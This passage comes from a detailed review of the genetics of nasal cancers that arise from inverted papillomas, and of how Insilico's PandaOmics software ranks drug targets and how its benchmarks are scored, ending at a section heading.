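Pathologists may also draw the line between papilloma and dysplasia in different places. If an area labelled "papilloma" contained some early dysplasia, the dysplasia's mutations would look as if they had arisen in benign tissue. In the Korean study, dysplasia and cancer had the same TP53 and CDKN2A status in six of seven pairs. In the seventh, the dysplasia had a TP53 mutation that the cancer lacked, so that cancer may have grown from a different part of the papilloma.

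Kwon and colleagues may also have missed some of the tumour's mutations, because they took their normal samples from the lining next to it. If that lining already carried some of the same mutations, the analysis would have discarded them as inherited. The papillomas they studied also came from the same period as the cancers. Tissue removed years before a cancer appeared would give a better test of timing.

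The evidence suggests that the mutations are usually present by the time tissue becomes dysplastic, and sometimes earlier. A cheap stain may be enough to detect them. Four of the six Korean papillomas that lay beside a cancer stained abnormally for p53 or p16, while all six from patients without cancer stained normally. Researchers would have to test many more papillomas and follow the patients for years before surgeons could rely on the stain.

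### EGFR mutations and HPV

TP53 and CDKN2A are linked to the step from papilloma to cancer. Researchers have proposed that the papilloma itself begins with either a mutation in the gene EGFR or infection with HPV.

EGFR encodes a cell-surface receptor that signals the cell to divide when a growth factor binds to it. The mutations typical of inverted papilloma add a few DNA letters to a part of the gene called exon 20, which keeps the receptor active even without a growth factor. This makes EGFR an oncogene, a gene that drives growth when overactive, and a drug can in principle block the overactive protein.

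The case for two routes comes mainly from the Michigan group. Of the 29 carcinomas Brown and colleagues examined, 21 had an EGFR mutation and 5 had a KRAS mutation, the mutation typical of oncocytic papillomas. No tumour had both. Of the remaining three, two contained HPV type 11, a low-risk type, and the virus test failed on the third. So every tumour with complete results had exactly one of the three changes. This suggests that the changes have similar effects, because a cell that already has one would then gain little from another. In all 11 pairs of papilloma and cancer, the two tumours had the same EGFR and KRAS status, which is good evidence that the cancer grew out of the papilloma. Dal Cin (2025), in *Sinonasal papillomas*, also describes EGFR mutations and HPV infection in inverted papillomas as mutually exclusive.

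EGFR mutations are much rarer in SNSCC as a whole, as expected if they are typical of papillomas. *Onco-Ontogeny of Squamous Cell Cancer of the First Pharyngeal Arch Derivatives*, a 2024 review, gives a range of 6 to 15%. If about 15% of SNSCCs are linked to a papilloma and about 70% of those have an EGFR mutation, papilloma-linked tumours with the mutation would make up about 10% of all SNSCCs. EGFR mutations may therefore be rare in SNSCC that arises without a papilloma.

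The rate of EGFR mutations in papillomas varies widely between studies. *Mismatch Repair Deficiency and Somatic Mutations in Human Sinonasal Tumors* reports EGFR exon 20 mutations in 25 of 28 inverted papillomas (89%). The table lists the rates Kwon and colleagues collected from other groups, their own rate, and a carcinoma rate for Michigan cited by Yasukawa and colleagues.

| Patients | Papillomas with an EGFR mutation | Carcinomas from papillomas with an EGFR mutation |
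|---|---|---|
| United States (Michigan), 2015 | 88% | 77% |
| Japan, 2018 | 90% | 88% |
| Japan (Hokkaido), 2018 | 20% | 0% |
| Italy, 2019 | 72% | 30% |
| China, 2019 | 78% | Not studied |
| Spain, 2020 | 38% | 50% |
| South Korea, 2024 | 0% | 0% |

Kwon and colleagues considered two explanations for their result. One is geography, but the two Japanese studies differ from each other as much as studies from any two countries do. The other is that papillomas without an EGFR mutation are more likely to turn malignant, as the Italian group found over five years of follow-up. That could explain a low mutation rate in the carcinomas, but not in the six papillomas from patients without cancer. If the true rate were 72%, the chance of finding no mutation in all six would be about 1 in 2,000. The software may also have missed mutations, because it detects inserted DNA letters less reliably than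 substituted ones.

The evidence on HPV is just as inconsistent. In high-risk types, the E6 protein destroys p53 and the E7 protein disables RB, which removes the same controls on cell division that TP53 and CDKN2A mutations remove in other tumours. One of the 14 Korean carcinomas had HPV type 16 and no mutation in TP53 or CDKN2A. The low-risk type that Brown and colleagues found is harder to explain, since its E6 and E7 have only weak effects on p53 and RB.

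Tong, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A metagenomic analysis of the virome of inverted papilloma*, found high-risk HPV far more often. They used an array of 62,886 probes that bind to viral DNA and RNA. They found HPV-16 in 14% of normal control samples, 42% of papillomas without dysplasia, 70% of cancers that had not yet invaded and 73% of invasive cancers. HPV-18 rose similarly, from 14% of controls to 74% of invasive cancers. They detected the gene for HPV-18's E6 protein in 0% of controls and 77% of invasive cancers.

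If these rates are right, and if EGFR mutations and HPV exclude each other, then at most about a quarter of IP-SNSCCs can have an EGFR mutation, which contradicts most of the table. This may be because the probes detect traces of virus that play no part in the tumour, as the positive control samples suggest. But it isn't clear why such traces would become more common with each stage of the disease.

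In *Multiple DNA Viruses and HPV Integration in Inverted Papilloma* (2025), Jauhiainen, Pyöriä and colleagues, a Finnish group, tested samples from 28 people with a papilloma, six of whom developed IP-SNSCC. They found HPV-16 in two of the six cancers and in benign tissue removed earlier from the same two patients, so in those patients the virus was present before the cancer. None of the 22 people without cancer had HPV-16. In some samples they also found stretches of DNA that were part viral and part human, a sign that the virus had inserted itself into the patient's genome.

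For SNSCC in general, Henrion, Costes‐Martineau and colleagues (2025) report in *Oncogenic Human Papillomaviruses Drive One‐Third of Sinonasal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* that high-risk HPV and gene mutations can occur in the same tumour, so a tumour with the virus may still have mutations worth looking for. This doesn't refute the rule about EGFR in papillomas.

The two-route theory therefore fits the Michigan patients well but the Korean patients poorly, because 13 of the 14 Korean carcinomas had neither an EGFR mutation nor HPV. EGFR mutations are common in most patient groups and are the best-supported starting point for the disease. HPV probably contributes to a minority of cases. Insilico's announcement mentions neither EGFR nor HPV, although the exome data would normally reveal an EGFR mutation.

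### Mutations in mitochondrial DNA

The most detailed DNA study of SNSCC came from Johns Hopkins University, one of Insilico's partners in the 2026 study. Zamuner and colleagues sequenced tumours from 56 patients, 37 with active high-risk HPV and 19 without. They had matching normal DNA for seven of the tumours without HPV, and TP53, NOTCH1 and KRAS were each mutated in three of those seven. The tumours with HPV most often had mutations in other genes, including KMT2D and FGFR3.

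They also found recurrent mutations in two mitochondrial genes, MT-ND4 and MT-ND5. A small number of sites accounted for 7 of the 15 mutations in MT-ND4 and 8 of the 17 in MT-ND5. Both genes encode parts of complex I, the first enzyme in the chain of reactions that mitochondria use to release energy with oxygen. Many of the mutations inserted or removed DNA letters in a way that would garble the rest of the protein. A cell with a broken complex I may have to get more of its energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen, so these mutations could in theory cause the kind of metabolic change that Insilico reports.

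But the study can't show whether they do so in IP-SNSCC, because Zamuner and colleagues excluded cancers related to inverted papilloma. They also found the recurrent mitochondrial mutations only in tumours with HPV, which may be due to the method. They sequenced the whole genome of the tumours with HPV but only the exome of the others, and exome kits are generally designed to capture nuclear genes. Most of the tumours with HPV also lacked matching normal DNA. Zamuner and colleagues call for further work on what the mutations do.

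Brown and colleagues suggested that tobacco may contribute to many papilloma-related cancers, because damage to both TP53 and CDKN2A is common in smokers' other head and neck cancers. Tobacco smoke leaves a characteristic pattern of single-letter DNA changes across the genome. About 60% of the Johns Hopkins patients had smoked, but Zamuner and colleagues found no excess of that pattern in either HPV-positive or HPV-negative tumours. Nobody appears to have published the same test for IP-SNSCC, but Insilico's exome data could be used to run it.

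### Gene activity and the four changes

Insilico reports broad changes between papilloma and cancer in the cell cycle, the extracellular matrix, immune signalling and metabolism. Three other studies of gene activity provide a comparison, but only one included papillomas.

*Targeted gene expression profiling of inverted papilloma and squamous cell carcinoma* (Tong, Koptyra and colleagues, 2022) measured 2,560 RNA transcripts already linked to solid tumours in 24 samples. Early cancers that had not yet invaded differed from papillomas without dysplasia in the levels of 351 transcripts, and invasive cancers differed from them in 674. Eleven genes became more active from one stage to the next.

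In January 2026, You, Park and colleagues published *Single‐Nucleus Multi‐Omics Reveals Hypoxia‐Driven Angiogenic Programs and Their Epigenetic Control*, a study of SNSCC that covered all genes. They compared seven tumours with seven samples of normal lining. They then measured RNA in about 18,000 individual cell nuclei from two of the tumours and from two healthy people. Measuring nuclei individually shows which cells are responsible for a change. Three of the seven tumours, including one of the two used for the single-nucleus measurements, had a background of inverted papilloma.

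Yuan, Wang and colleagues followed in October 2026 with *Reanalysis of public bulk and single-nucleus transcriptomes identifies widespread tumor-normal dysregulation*. They mainly used a public data set of seven tumours and seven normal samples, plus single-nucleus data from one tumour and one healthy person. The sample numbers and labels match those of You and colleagues, so the two studies almost certainly describe the same patients. Their agreement therefore shows that the analysis is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the biology is the same in other patients.

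Yuan and colleagues listed 5,732 altered genes and You and colleagues listed 806, apparently from the same 14 samples. Much of the difference arises because You and colleagues counted only genes that changed at least twofold. A count of altered genes means little without the threshold used, and Insilico's announcement gives neither a count nor a threshold.

The cell-cycle change is the best established of the four. A study by You and colleagues found higher activity in genes that cells use to divide, and the cell-cycle group shifted most among the groups of genes that Yuan and colleagues scored. The DNA studies also support this change. TP53 or CDKN2A was damaged in 28 of the 29 Michigan carcinomas, and 13 of the 14 Korean ones had a mutation in one of those genes, a complete loss of p16 or an HPV infection. Insilico's statement that no single mutation dominated can be true of each gene and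 still understate how regularly these tumours lose the same controls on cell division.

**Extracellular matrix.** Tong and colleagues had already found this matrix change between papilloma and cancer. Four of their 11 genes encode collagens, the main structural proteins of the matrix, and several others encode proteins that build the matrix, cut it or attach cells to it. In the tumours that You and colleagues studied, the high collagen activity was in fibroblasts, so a difference in the mix of cells could account for part of the change. But fibroblasts in tumours also made more collagen RNA than those in healthy tissue, so the mix of cells isn't the whole explanation.

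**Immune signalling.** Insilico reports that immune signalling is disrupted but not whether it increases or decreases. A study by You and colleagues found more macrophages, which engulf debris and can either attack or protect a tumour, and fewer plasma cells, which make antibodies. Genes for interleukins, a family of immune signals, were more active, while genes for complement, a set of proteins that helps antibodies kill cells, were less active. Yuan and colleagues identified four immune-related genes as possible markers (CD74, CCL5, IL32 and HLA-DRA), and all four were more active in a nasal cancer cell line than in normal airway cells. The cancer line contains no immune cells, so cancer cells can evidently produce this increase themselves. But the study compared only one cancer line with one line from the lung's airways, and the difference between them could have many causes.

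**Metabolism.** You and colleagues found that genes for breaking down sugar and coping with low oxygen were more active in the tumours they studied, and they used single-nucleus data to trace much of this activity to the cancer cells. One group of oxygen-starved cancer cells released signals that attract new blood vessels, and patients whose tumours had more of this group's activity tended to do worse. Low oxygen may also be a simple cause of the metabolic change, because a tumour that outgrows its blood supply has to rely on sugar whether or not its mitochondrial DNA has mutations.

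All four changes were thus known in SNSCC before July 2026. The 2026 study could add the comparison with papilloma. The study by You and colleagues compared cancer only with normal lining, so the immune and metabolic changes it found might already be present in benign papilloma. If so, they would do little to explain why papilloma becomes malignant. Insilico's matched samples could settle this if the full results show which changes occur between normal tissue and papilloma and which occur between papilloma and cancer. The earlier RNA study of 37 patients, which also ranged from papilloma to invasive cancer, would be the natural check on the answer.

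### The claim to be first

Insilico Medicine calls its study the first comprehensive molecular characterisation of IP-SNSCC and, in a subheading, the first multi-omic map. The word "comprehensive" has no agreed meaning in this field. In 2021, Brown and colleagues called their 133-gene study the first comprehensive assessment of mutations and copy number changes in papilloma-related carcinomas. Johns Hopkins Medicine described Zamuner and colleagues' work as the "first known comprehensive genome-wide characterization" of SNSCC with and without HPV. All of these claims, including Insilico's, are defensible if one reads their qualifications closely.

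Besides the DNA and RNA studies above, researchers have studied DNA methylation, the chemical tags that help determine which genes a cell uses. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of DNA methylation gene expression profiles in GEO dataset*, reanalysed public data on five papillomas and five cancers that had arisen from papillomas, and found methylation differences between the two groups at 56 of about 481,000 sites. They then stained tissue from 115 other patients for the proteins of five of the genes involved. One protein, MAML2, was present in all 20 of the lowest-grade papillomas but missing from 5 of the 13 cancers.

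| Study | DNA measurements | RNA measurements | Tissues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasukawa and colleagues | 26 genes | None | Papilloma, dysplasia, cancer |
| Brown and colleagues | 133 genes | None | Papilloma, cancer |
| Tong and colleagues | None | 2,560 transcripts | Papilloma, early cancer, invasive cancer |
| Kwon and colleagues | Exome | None | Normal, papilloma, dysplasia, cancer |
| Mu and colleagues | Methylation | None | Papilloma, cancer |
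| Zamuner and colleagues | Exome or whole genome | None | SNSCC unrelated to papilloma, some normal |
| You and colleagues | Methylation | All genes | Normal, SNSCC with and without papilloma |
| Insilico Medicine | Exome and mitochondrial DNA | All genes | Normal, papilloma, cancer |

Several parts of the 2026 study had clear precedents. Two years earlier, Kwon et al. had sequenced the exomes of normal tissue, papilloma and cancer from the same patients, and they cite an even earlier exome study of malignant transformation. Other groups had measured RNA across the stages of the disease. You et al. had also described their study of seven tumours, three with a papilloma background, as "multi-omic", although they didn't look for mutations.

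None of the earlier studies in the table combined exome and RNA sequencing of normal tissue, papilloma and cancer from the same patients, and none of the papilloma studies sequenced the whole mitochondrial genome. The combination therefore appears to be new. Insilico would have a strong case for that narrower claim, but "first comprehensive molecular characterisation", taken at face value, wrongly implies that little was known about the disease before.

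Combining DNA and RNA data is useful if researchers connect the measurements within each patient. They could check, for example, whether cell-cycle genes become active only in papillomas that have already lost p16, or whether the metabolic change is stronger in tumours with damaged mitochondrial genes. Separate studies of DNA and RNA can't answer these questions because their samples come from different patients. Insilico says its researchers integrated the genomic and RNA data, but it reports no link between a particular mutation and a change in gene activity.

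## How PandaOmics ranks genes

PandaOmics gives every gene a score for each kind of evidence and then adds up the scores. The software runs online, and Insilico sells access to it. *PandaOmics* (2024), the company's methods paper, describes the software as a way to find targets from molecular measurements and biomedical texts.

Three studies of other diseases show how researchers use PandaOmics, though the sinonasal study may have used different settings. *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* (Pun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is about ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. *Utilizing AI for the Identification and Validation of Novel Therapeutic Targets* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is about endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform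 Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation* (Chung, Leung and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the sinonasal study. It covers nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. All three teams included Insilico employees.

### Comparing diseased and normal tissue

Researchers begin by choosing data sets on gene activity in both diseased and normal tissue. Chung and colleagues found nine public data sets on nasopharyngeal carcinoma and used four, which together had 153 tumour samples and 41 healthy ones. They rejected the other five because the samples typically contained too few tumour cells and too many immune and supporting cells. Liu and colleagues started with 12 data sets on endometriosis and dropped one because its results conflicted with those of 7 of the other 11. That left 437 samples from patients and 216 controls.

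Chung and colleagues next used limma to measure how much each gene's activity differs between diseased and normal tissue in each data set, and Stouffer's method to combine the results. In its simplest form, Stouffer's method converts each data set's p-value into a z-score, which measures how far the result lies from zero in standard errors. It then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of data sets. For example, if a gene has a z-score of 1.5 in each of four data sets, no single result is significant (p = 0.13), but the combined score is 6/2 = 3, which is significant (p = 0.003).

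Researchers also check whether a gene changes in the same direction in different data sets. For brain and spinal cord tissue, Pun and colleagues required the same direction in at least 80% of the comparisons for familial ALS, sporadic ALS, or both. They had five familial comparisons and seven sporadic ones, so a gene had to change in the same direction in at least four of the five or six of the seven. An unaffected gene, equally likely to go up or down in each comparison, would meet the first condition 37.5% of the time and the second 12.5% of the time. About 45% of unaffected genes would meet at least one, so the rest of the method has to filter them out.

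Researchers with a single group of patients can't check their results across data sets in this way unless they add public data. Without it, they can only check whether a gene changes in the same direction in most of their own patients.

### The 23 scores

PandaOmics has 23 scores, each from 0 to 1, for how strongly a gene is associated with a disease. Liu and colleagues divide them into 13 molecular scores and 10 text-based scores, which include funding and expert attention. The table uses the names from *High-confidence cancer patient stratification through multiomics investigation of DNA repair disorders*, which applied PandaOmics to sarcomas.

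| Type of score | Names | What the scores reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular (13) | Expression, Pathway, Mutations, Relevance, Causal Inference, Overexpression/Knockout, Network Neighbors, Interactome Community, Mutated/Disease Submodules, Heterogeneous Graph Walk, Matrix Factorization | Gene activity, DNA changes, experiments on genes, and links between genes |
| Text (4) | Attention, Trend, Attention Spike, Evidence | How much has been written about the gene, and whether interest is growing |
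| Funding (3) | Grant Funding, Funding per Publication, Grant Size | How much money research on the gene attracts |
| Expert attention (3) | Average Hirsch, Impact Factor, Credibility Attention Index | The standing of the scientists and journals that publish on the gene |

PandaOmics calculates these scores from a library that Insilico Medicine says contains 1.3 million molecular samples, 47 million publications, 5.5 million patents, 3.2 million grants and nearly a million clinical trial records.

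Even the molecular scores depend heavily on this library. *Lysosomal cystine export regulates mTORC1 signaling*, which used PandaOmics to study an inherited kidney disease, lists their sources, including studies of inherited variants, known mutations, maps of protein interactions, and experiments in which researchers switched genes off or made them overactive. Most of this information predates any new study. Only some of the 13 scores are what that paper calls complex AI-based models, and the rest are standard bioinformatics.

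A pathway score combines changes across a group of genes that work together. Insilico's algorithm for this, iPANDA, accounts for how much each gene's activity changes and how the genes are connected within the pathway.

PandaOmics gives all the scores equal weight in the overall ranking. If the overall score is a simple average, raising a gene's Expression score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.04 to the total. The ten scores for text, funding and expert attention carry 43% of the weight. They tend to rise together, because a gene with many papers usually attracts grants and prominent scientists too. Equal weighting can therefore count a gene's popularity several times.

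### Random walks and matrix factorisation

Two of the molecular scores use methods that predict links nobody has yet reported. The first is a random walk on a network of known links between genes, diseases and other items. A simulated walker starts at the disease and repeatedly follows a random link, sometimes jumping back to the start. Genes that the walker frequently visits receive a high score.

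In a small invented network, a disease is linked to two known genes, A and B. Gene C is linked to both A and B, while gene D is linked only to B. At each step the walker has a 50% chance of jumping back to the disease and otherwise follows a random link. In the long run it spends 57% of its time at the disease, 16% at A, 17% at B, 7% at C and 3% at D. Neither C nor D is linked directly to the disease, but C is the better candidate because it is linked to both known genes.

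The weakness is that the links in a network depend on what researchers have looked for. A gene that thousands of laboratories have studied will have more recorded links than an obscure one, so the walker will reach it more often, even if both genes have the same number of links in the cell.

The second method, matrix factorisation, starts from a large table. In the usual version, each row is a gene, each column is a disease, and a cell contains a 1 if researchers have linked the two. Most cells are empty. As *HetIG-PreDiG*, a paper on predicting disease genes, explains, the method looks for hidden factors behind the known links. Each gene gets a short list of numbers, and each disease gets a list of the same length. The predicted link is

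g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … 

where the g's are the gene's numbers and the d's are the disease's. The software chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known cells and then uses the same formula to fill in the empty ones. Film recommendations can work in the same way, with viewers in place of diseases.

Suppose there are two hidden factors, which happen to correspond to cell division and inflammation. A gene with the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 and a disease with the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 have a predicted link of (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75. The software can make this prediction even if nobody has studied the gene in that disease. PandaOmics uses the non-negative version, in which no number can be below zero, so factors can only add to a link.

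Rare diseases are difficult for both methods. If IP-SNSCC has few recorded links to genes, the walker has few paths to follow from it, and its column in the table contains little data for calculating the disease's numbers. Researchers could use the links for a broader disease, such as squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck, but the prediction would then be less specific to cancers that arise from a papilloma.

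### Druggability, safety and novelty

After scoring the genes, researchers filter out those that would make poor targets for their purpose, which can greatly shorten the list. According to Insilico Medicine, roughly 4,500 of the about 20,000 protein-coding genes are druggable, and all approved drugs act on only 716 targets.

Liu and colleagues describe three main filters:

- **Druggability:** whether the protein belongs to a family that small molecules can usually act on, and whether chemists already have a molecule that acts on it.
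- **Safety:** whether the gene is missing from a database of essential genes, which cells can't survive without, and whether people have already taken drugs against its protein in trials.
- **Novelty:** how much scientists have published on the gene, as measured by Insilico's own software.

Researchers can also filter by tissue, gene family and stage of drug development.

In the ALS study, the druggability filter removed three of the best-known ALS genes, TARDBP, C9orf72 and FUS, because they belonged to none of the software's druggable classes. Pun and colleagues also left out SOD1, which ranked in the top ten of one list, because its role was already well known. In 2023, US regulators approved tofersen, an ALS drug that acts on the RNA copied from SOD1 instead of on the protein. A filter designed around small molecules can miss opportunities like this. In IP-SNSCC, it could also remove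 TP53 and CDKN2A, the two genes most clearly linked to the cancer, and leave only targets elsewhere in the cell.

The safety filter is only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues' analysis classed ITGB2 as safe because approved drugs already acted on its protein and the gene wasn't on the list of essential genes. But people born without a working copy of ITGB2 have a severe immune deficiency. Lifitegrast, the approved drug that Liu and colleagues chose, is an eye drop, so its safety record doesn't show whether blocking the protein throughout the body would be safe.

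The same filter may also be too strict for cancer. Many cell-division genes are essential to every dividing cell, yet doctors use drugs that block such basic processes. Paclitaxel, for example, acts on tubulin, which cells need to divide. Removing essential genes could therefore remove part of the cell-cycle change that is well established in SNSCC.

### The high-confidence and novel lists

Pun and colleagues made two kinds of list, which resemble the two that Insilico reports for IP-SNSCC.

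For the high-confidence list, the researchers used all the molecular and text scores, one funding score and two expert scores. They kept only genes in druggable classes that already had an associated small molecule and weren't considered essential. For the novel list, they raised the novelty filter and ranked the genes again using only the molecular scores.

The choice of scores can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a famous gene averages 0.8 on the ten scores for text, funding and experts and 0.4 on the 13 molecular scores, while an obscure gene averages 0.1 and 0.6. The famous gene ranks higher when all 23 scores are averaged (0.57 to 0.38), but the obscure gene ranks higher on the molecular scores alone (0.6 to 0.4).

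Liu and colleagues call genes "high-confidence" targets if they are well studied in other diseases and already have approved drugs. The label doesn't mean that researchers are confident the target will work in this cancer. Novel targets are genes whose function or role in disease is poorly understood.

People also make the final choice. In the ALS study, Pun and colleagues examined the top 50 genes on each of 12 lists, which came from six analyses run with two settings each. They selected 28 genes, 17 high-confidence and 11 novel, after considering rank, consistency, druggability, safety and any clinical trials. Liu and colleagues reduced 98 candidates to three. Chung and colleagues chose five from what they describe as the top 100, although their table lists one of them at rank 171. That number may come from a different version of the list, but they don't explain it.

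A high rank also doesn't always mean a large or consistent change in the patients. HCK, one of the two novel targets for endometriosis, was more active in diseased tissue in 8 of 11 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only three. A gene unaffected by the disease would be more active in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. HCK's high rank came partly from good scores for its network neighbours and for causal inference. Insilico's sinonasal targets could also rank highly because of outside evidence, which is another reason to publish the individual scores along with the names.

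### The time-machine test

To check whether the scores have any predictive value, Insilico uses a time-machine test. Researchers train a model on data from before a given year and then check how highly it ranks targets that entered clinical trials after that year. Pun and colleagues measure success with an enrichment score:

log₂[(targets in top k / k) × (N / all known targets)]

Here k is the number of genes counted as the top of the list, and N is the number of genes ranked. The formula compares the share of known targets at the top with their share in the whole list. An enrichment score of 0 means the top of the list is no better than a random selection, and each extra point means the ratio between the two shares doubles.

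Suppose a disease has 50 known targets among 20,000 genes, and five of them are in the model's top 100. A random selection of 100 genes would contain 0.25 known targets on average, so the model's top 100 contains 20 times as many as expected by chance. The enrichment score is log₂(20), or about 4.3. Even so, 45 of the 50 known targets are outside the top 100, and 95 of the top 100 genes aren't known targets.

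Pun and colleagues also calculate how likely such a result would be by chance. In this example, a random selection would contain at least five known targets about once in 200,000 attempts.

The enrichment formula works badly for diseases with few known targets. If none of a disease's known targets is in the top k, Pun and colleagues replace the count of zero with 0.1, because zero has no logarithm. For a disease with 50 known targets, a complete miss in the top 100 then correctly gets a negative score, −1.3. But for a disease with only one known target, a complete miss gives (0.1/100) × (20,000/1) = 20, which becomes a score of 4.3, the same as for finding five targets out of 50. Insilico may avoid the problem by testing only diseases with many targets, but then the test provides no direct evidence about a disease like IP-SNSCC.

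### What the test rewards

The time-machine test scores a model on how well it predicts which targets companies will try. The model can't use information from after the cut-off year, which makes the test fair in one important respect. But companies usually work on a target for years before the first trial, and that work appears in papers, patents and grants. A model that counts mentions can therefore do well by detecting companies' existing interest, without capturing anything about the biology of the disease.

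The test also counts a target as a success once a drug against it enters a trial, even if the drug later fails, as most cancer drugs do. A good target that no company has tried counts as a miss, so the test is particularly unsuitable for the novel list, which is supposed to contain targets that companies have overlooked.

In *Clinical Advancement Forecasting*, Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues tried to predict a later step, progress beyond phase 2, from time-stamped evidence about pairs of target and disease. The top 2% of pairs in their ranking were as much as four to five times more likely to progress. This is harder to test because fewer drugs get that far, but the result matters more to patients. Progress to a larger trial still doesn't prove that a drug works.

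### TargetPro and TargetBench

In October 2025, Insilico Medicine (2025) announced a newer ranking model, Target Identification Pro (TargetPro), and a benchmark called TargetBench 1.0. TargetPro gives different weights to 22 of the PandaOmics scores. Insilico trained it separately for 38 diseases, using targets that had already reached clinical trials, to learn which scores matter most in each. The work first appeared as the preprint *Advancing Target Discovery Through Disease-Specific Integration of Multi-Modal Target Identification Models* and later in *Scientific Reports*.

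The main result is a precision at top K of 71.6%, meaning that 71.6% of the genes in TargetPro's first K places were known clinical targets. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in April that this was 1.7 to 5.5 times as high as the results of leading large language models. Open Targets, a free platform that uses public data to score links between genes and diseases, reached just under 20%.

| System | Known clinical targets among the top K genes |
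|---|---|
| TargetPro | 71.6% |
| Large language models | About 13 to 42% |
| Open Targets | Just under 20% |

The range for the language models comes from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the journal paper. The models included GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and BioGPT, all released in 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison is out of date. It was also uneven, because Insilico had trained TargetPro to recognise clinical targets in these diseases, while the general-purpose models only received a prompt.

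OwnYourAI also evaluates the ranking as a whole using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as one moves down the list and finds more of the known targets. TargetPro scored about 0.295. The individual scores ranged from 0.015, barely better than the 0.01 for random guessing, to 0.22, about three quarters of TargetPro's result. These results are a good argument against the equal weights in PandaOmics, at least if the aim is to predict which targets reach trials.

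Across all disease groups, the two most influential inputs were matrix factorisation and the Attention score, which counts how often texts mention a gene. In cancer, matrix factorisation came first, and molecular data mattered more than in immune, metabolic and neurological diseases, which is encouraging for a study based on tumour sequencing. But the Attention score may have made the test too easy. OwnYourAI describes five "stratified splits", in which researchers hide some of the genes during training and then try to predict them. Unlike the time-machine test, this doesn't necessarily hide later publications. If the texts include reports of the trials themselves, TargetPro could identify a clinical target from the publicity its trial received.

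TargetBench also assesses novel candidates, meaning genes that aren't yet clinical targets for the disease. Of those TargetPro proposed, 95.7% had a known three-dimensional structure, 86.5% were druggable, and 46% were already targets of approved drugs for other diseases. On average, each had more than 500 published sets of laboratory test data. These qualities let chemists start work sooner, but they also show that scientists already know most of these genes well.

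Insilico built both TargetPro and the benchmark on which it came first. Whoever designs a benchmark decides what counts as a good target. TargetBench 2.0, for example, adds commercial potential as a criterion. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and others can check them because the company has made TargetBench 1.0 public. OwnYourAI also lists Zhavoronkov and Izumchenko, who both worked on the sinonasal study, among the journal paper's authors.

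### Evidence from outside Insilico

Researchers with no stake in any of the systems could provide a stronger test. In *AI-Driven Drug Discovery*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026), who work at Chinese universities and a hospital, describe the 23 PandaOmics scores alongside other systems for finding cancer targets. But their article is a literature review, so it doesn't measure which system works best.

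Academic groups have tested their own systems in similar ways. MIDAS, presented in *Immunotherapy drug target identification using machine learning and patient-derived tumour explant validation*, did better than Open Targets and other methods on data split by date. Czech and colleagues report that their method was 1.5 to 2 times as effective as an Open Targets score. TargetPro's advantage over Open Targets looks larger, at more than 3.5 times, but the systems predicted different outcomes, so we can't tell from these figures which is best.

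Some groups also test their predictions in the laboratory. *A network medicine framework for multi-modal data integration in therapeutic target discovery* reports a system that recovered established targets for kidney cancer and then proposed five candidates, which the researchers tested in cells. The system's inputs included large screens in which scientists had switched off genes one at a time, so the ranking was already based partly on what happens when a gene stops working.

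A fair comparison would give every system the same data from before a fixed date and have each select the same number of genes. Outside researchers would then count how many of those genes led to drugs that helped patients. For a rare cancer, that could take decades, so laboratory tests are a more practical standard.

### Can AI bypass the small-data bottleneck?

Insilico says its approach bypasses the "small data" bottleneck in rare diseases. This is partly true, because knowledge from other diseases can reduce how much researchers have to prove with a small study. Researchers who want to repurpose a drug only need to consider the 716 targets of approved drugs instead of 20,000 genes. With the simple sign test and Bonferroni correction, they would need at least 15 matched pairs instead of 20. Outside evidence can also help them choose between two genes that look equally promising in the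 patient data, for example if one is known to drive a similar cancer.

The earlier PandaOmics studies had far more data, so they don't show how well the method works when data are scarce. Pun and colleagues combined 237 patient samples from brain and spinal cord tissue and analysed nerve cells grown from 135 patients. Some of their comparisons had only three patients, but they could check the results against other comparisons. Liu and colleagues had 437 patient samples. The software made it easier to combine these data, but other researchers had already collected most of them.

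When patient data are sparse, the ranking relies more on outside evidence, which favours well-studied genes. The Attention score counts mentions of a gene both in connection with the disease and in general, so a gene known for its role in other cancers can score well in IP-SNSCC even if nobody has studied it there. *Rediscovery is not discovery*, a blog post by Insilico's competitor Owkin, distinguishes between rediscovering known targets and finding new ones. For the second task, Owkin penalises "data magnets", apparently genes that rank highly because there is so much information about them.

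This bias matters less for the repurposing list, because every approved drug has been through years of research and its target is bound to be fairly well known. The greater risk is that the list contains mainly the usual cancer targets, which an oncologist could have suggested without sequencing any papillomas.

The novel list has the opposite problem. If Insilico used the ALS settings, it switched off the text, funding and expert scores, so the molecular evidence counted for more. In a simple average, the Expression score would then make up 1/13 of the total instead of 1/23. The novelty filter would also favour genes with few publications, which probably have fewer recorded links and experiments to support the other molecular scores. The patients' RNA data would therefore matter most for the genes researchers know least about. A chance result in a small group of patients could easily put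 such a gene near the top, with little outside evidence to correct the mistake.

The patients' data may also affect which genes reach the final ranking. Liu and colleagues first limited their search to genes with consistently higher activity in diseased tissue, which left 1,656. If the sinonasal study used a similar rule, a few unusual samples could have excluded a useful target, even if the other evidence for it was strong.

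Insilico could test the claim by repeating the ranking without the sinonasal patients, using only public data on related cancers. If the same targets ranked highest, the new samples would have added little to the choice. It could also leave out one patient at a time and check how much the top genes' ranks change. If removing any one patient changed the list substantially, the small-data problem would remain.

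## Laboratory and clinical tests of earlier PandaOmics targets

Researchers have tested PandaOmics targets for other diseases in flies, worms, cells and mice, and one target has led to a drug that is now in a phase 3 trial. Many of the targets passed, but the researchers report no comparison with genes chosen another way, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the software.

### Fruit flies and worms

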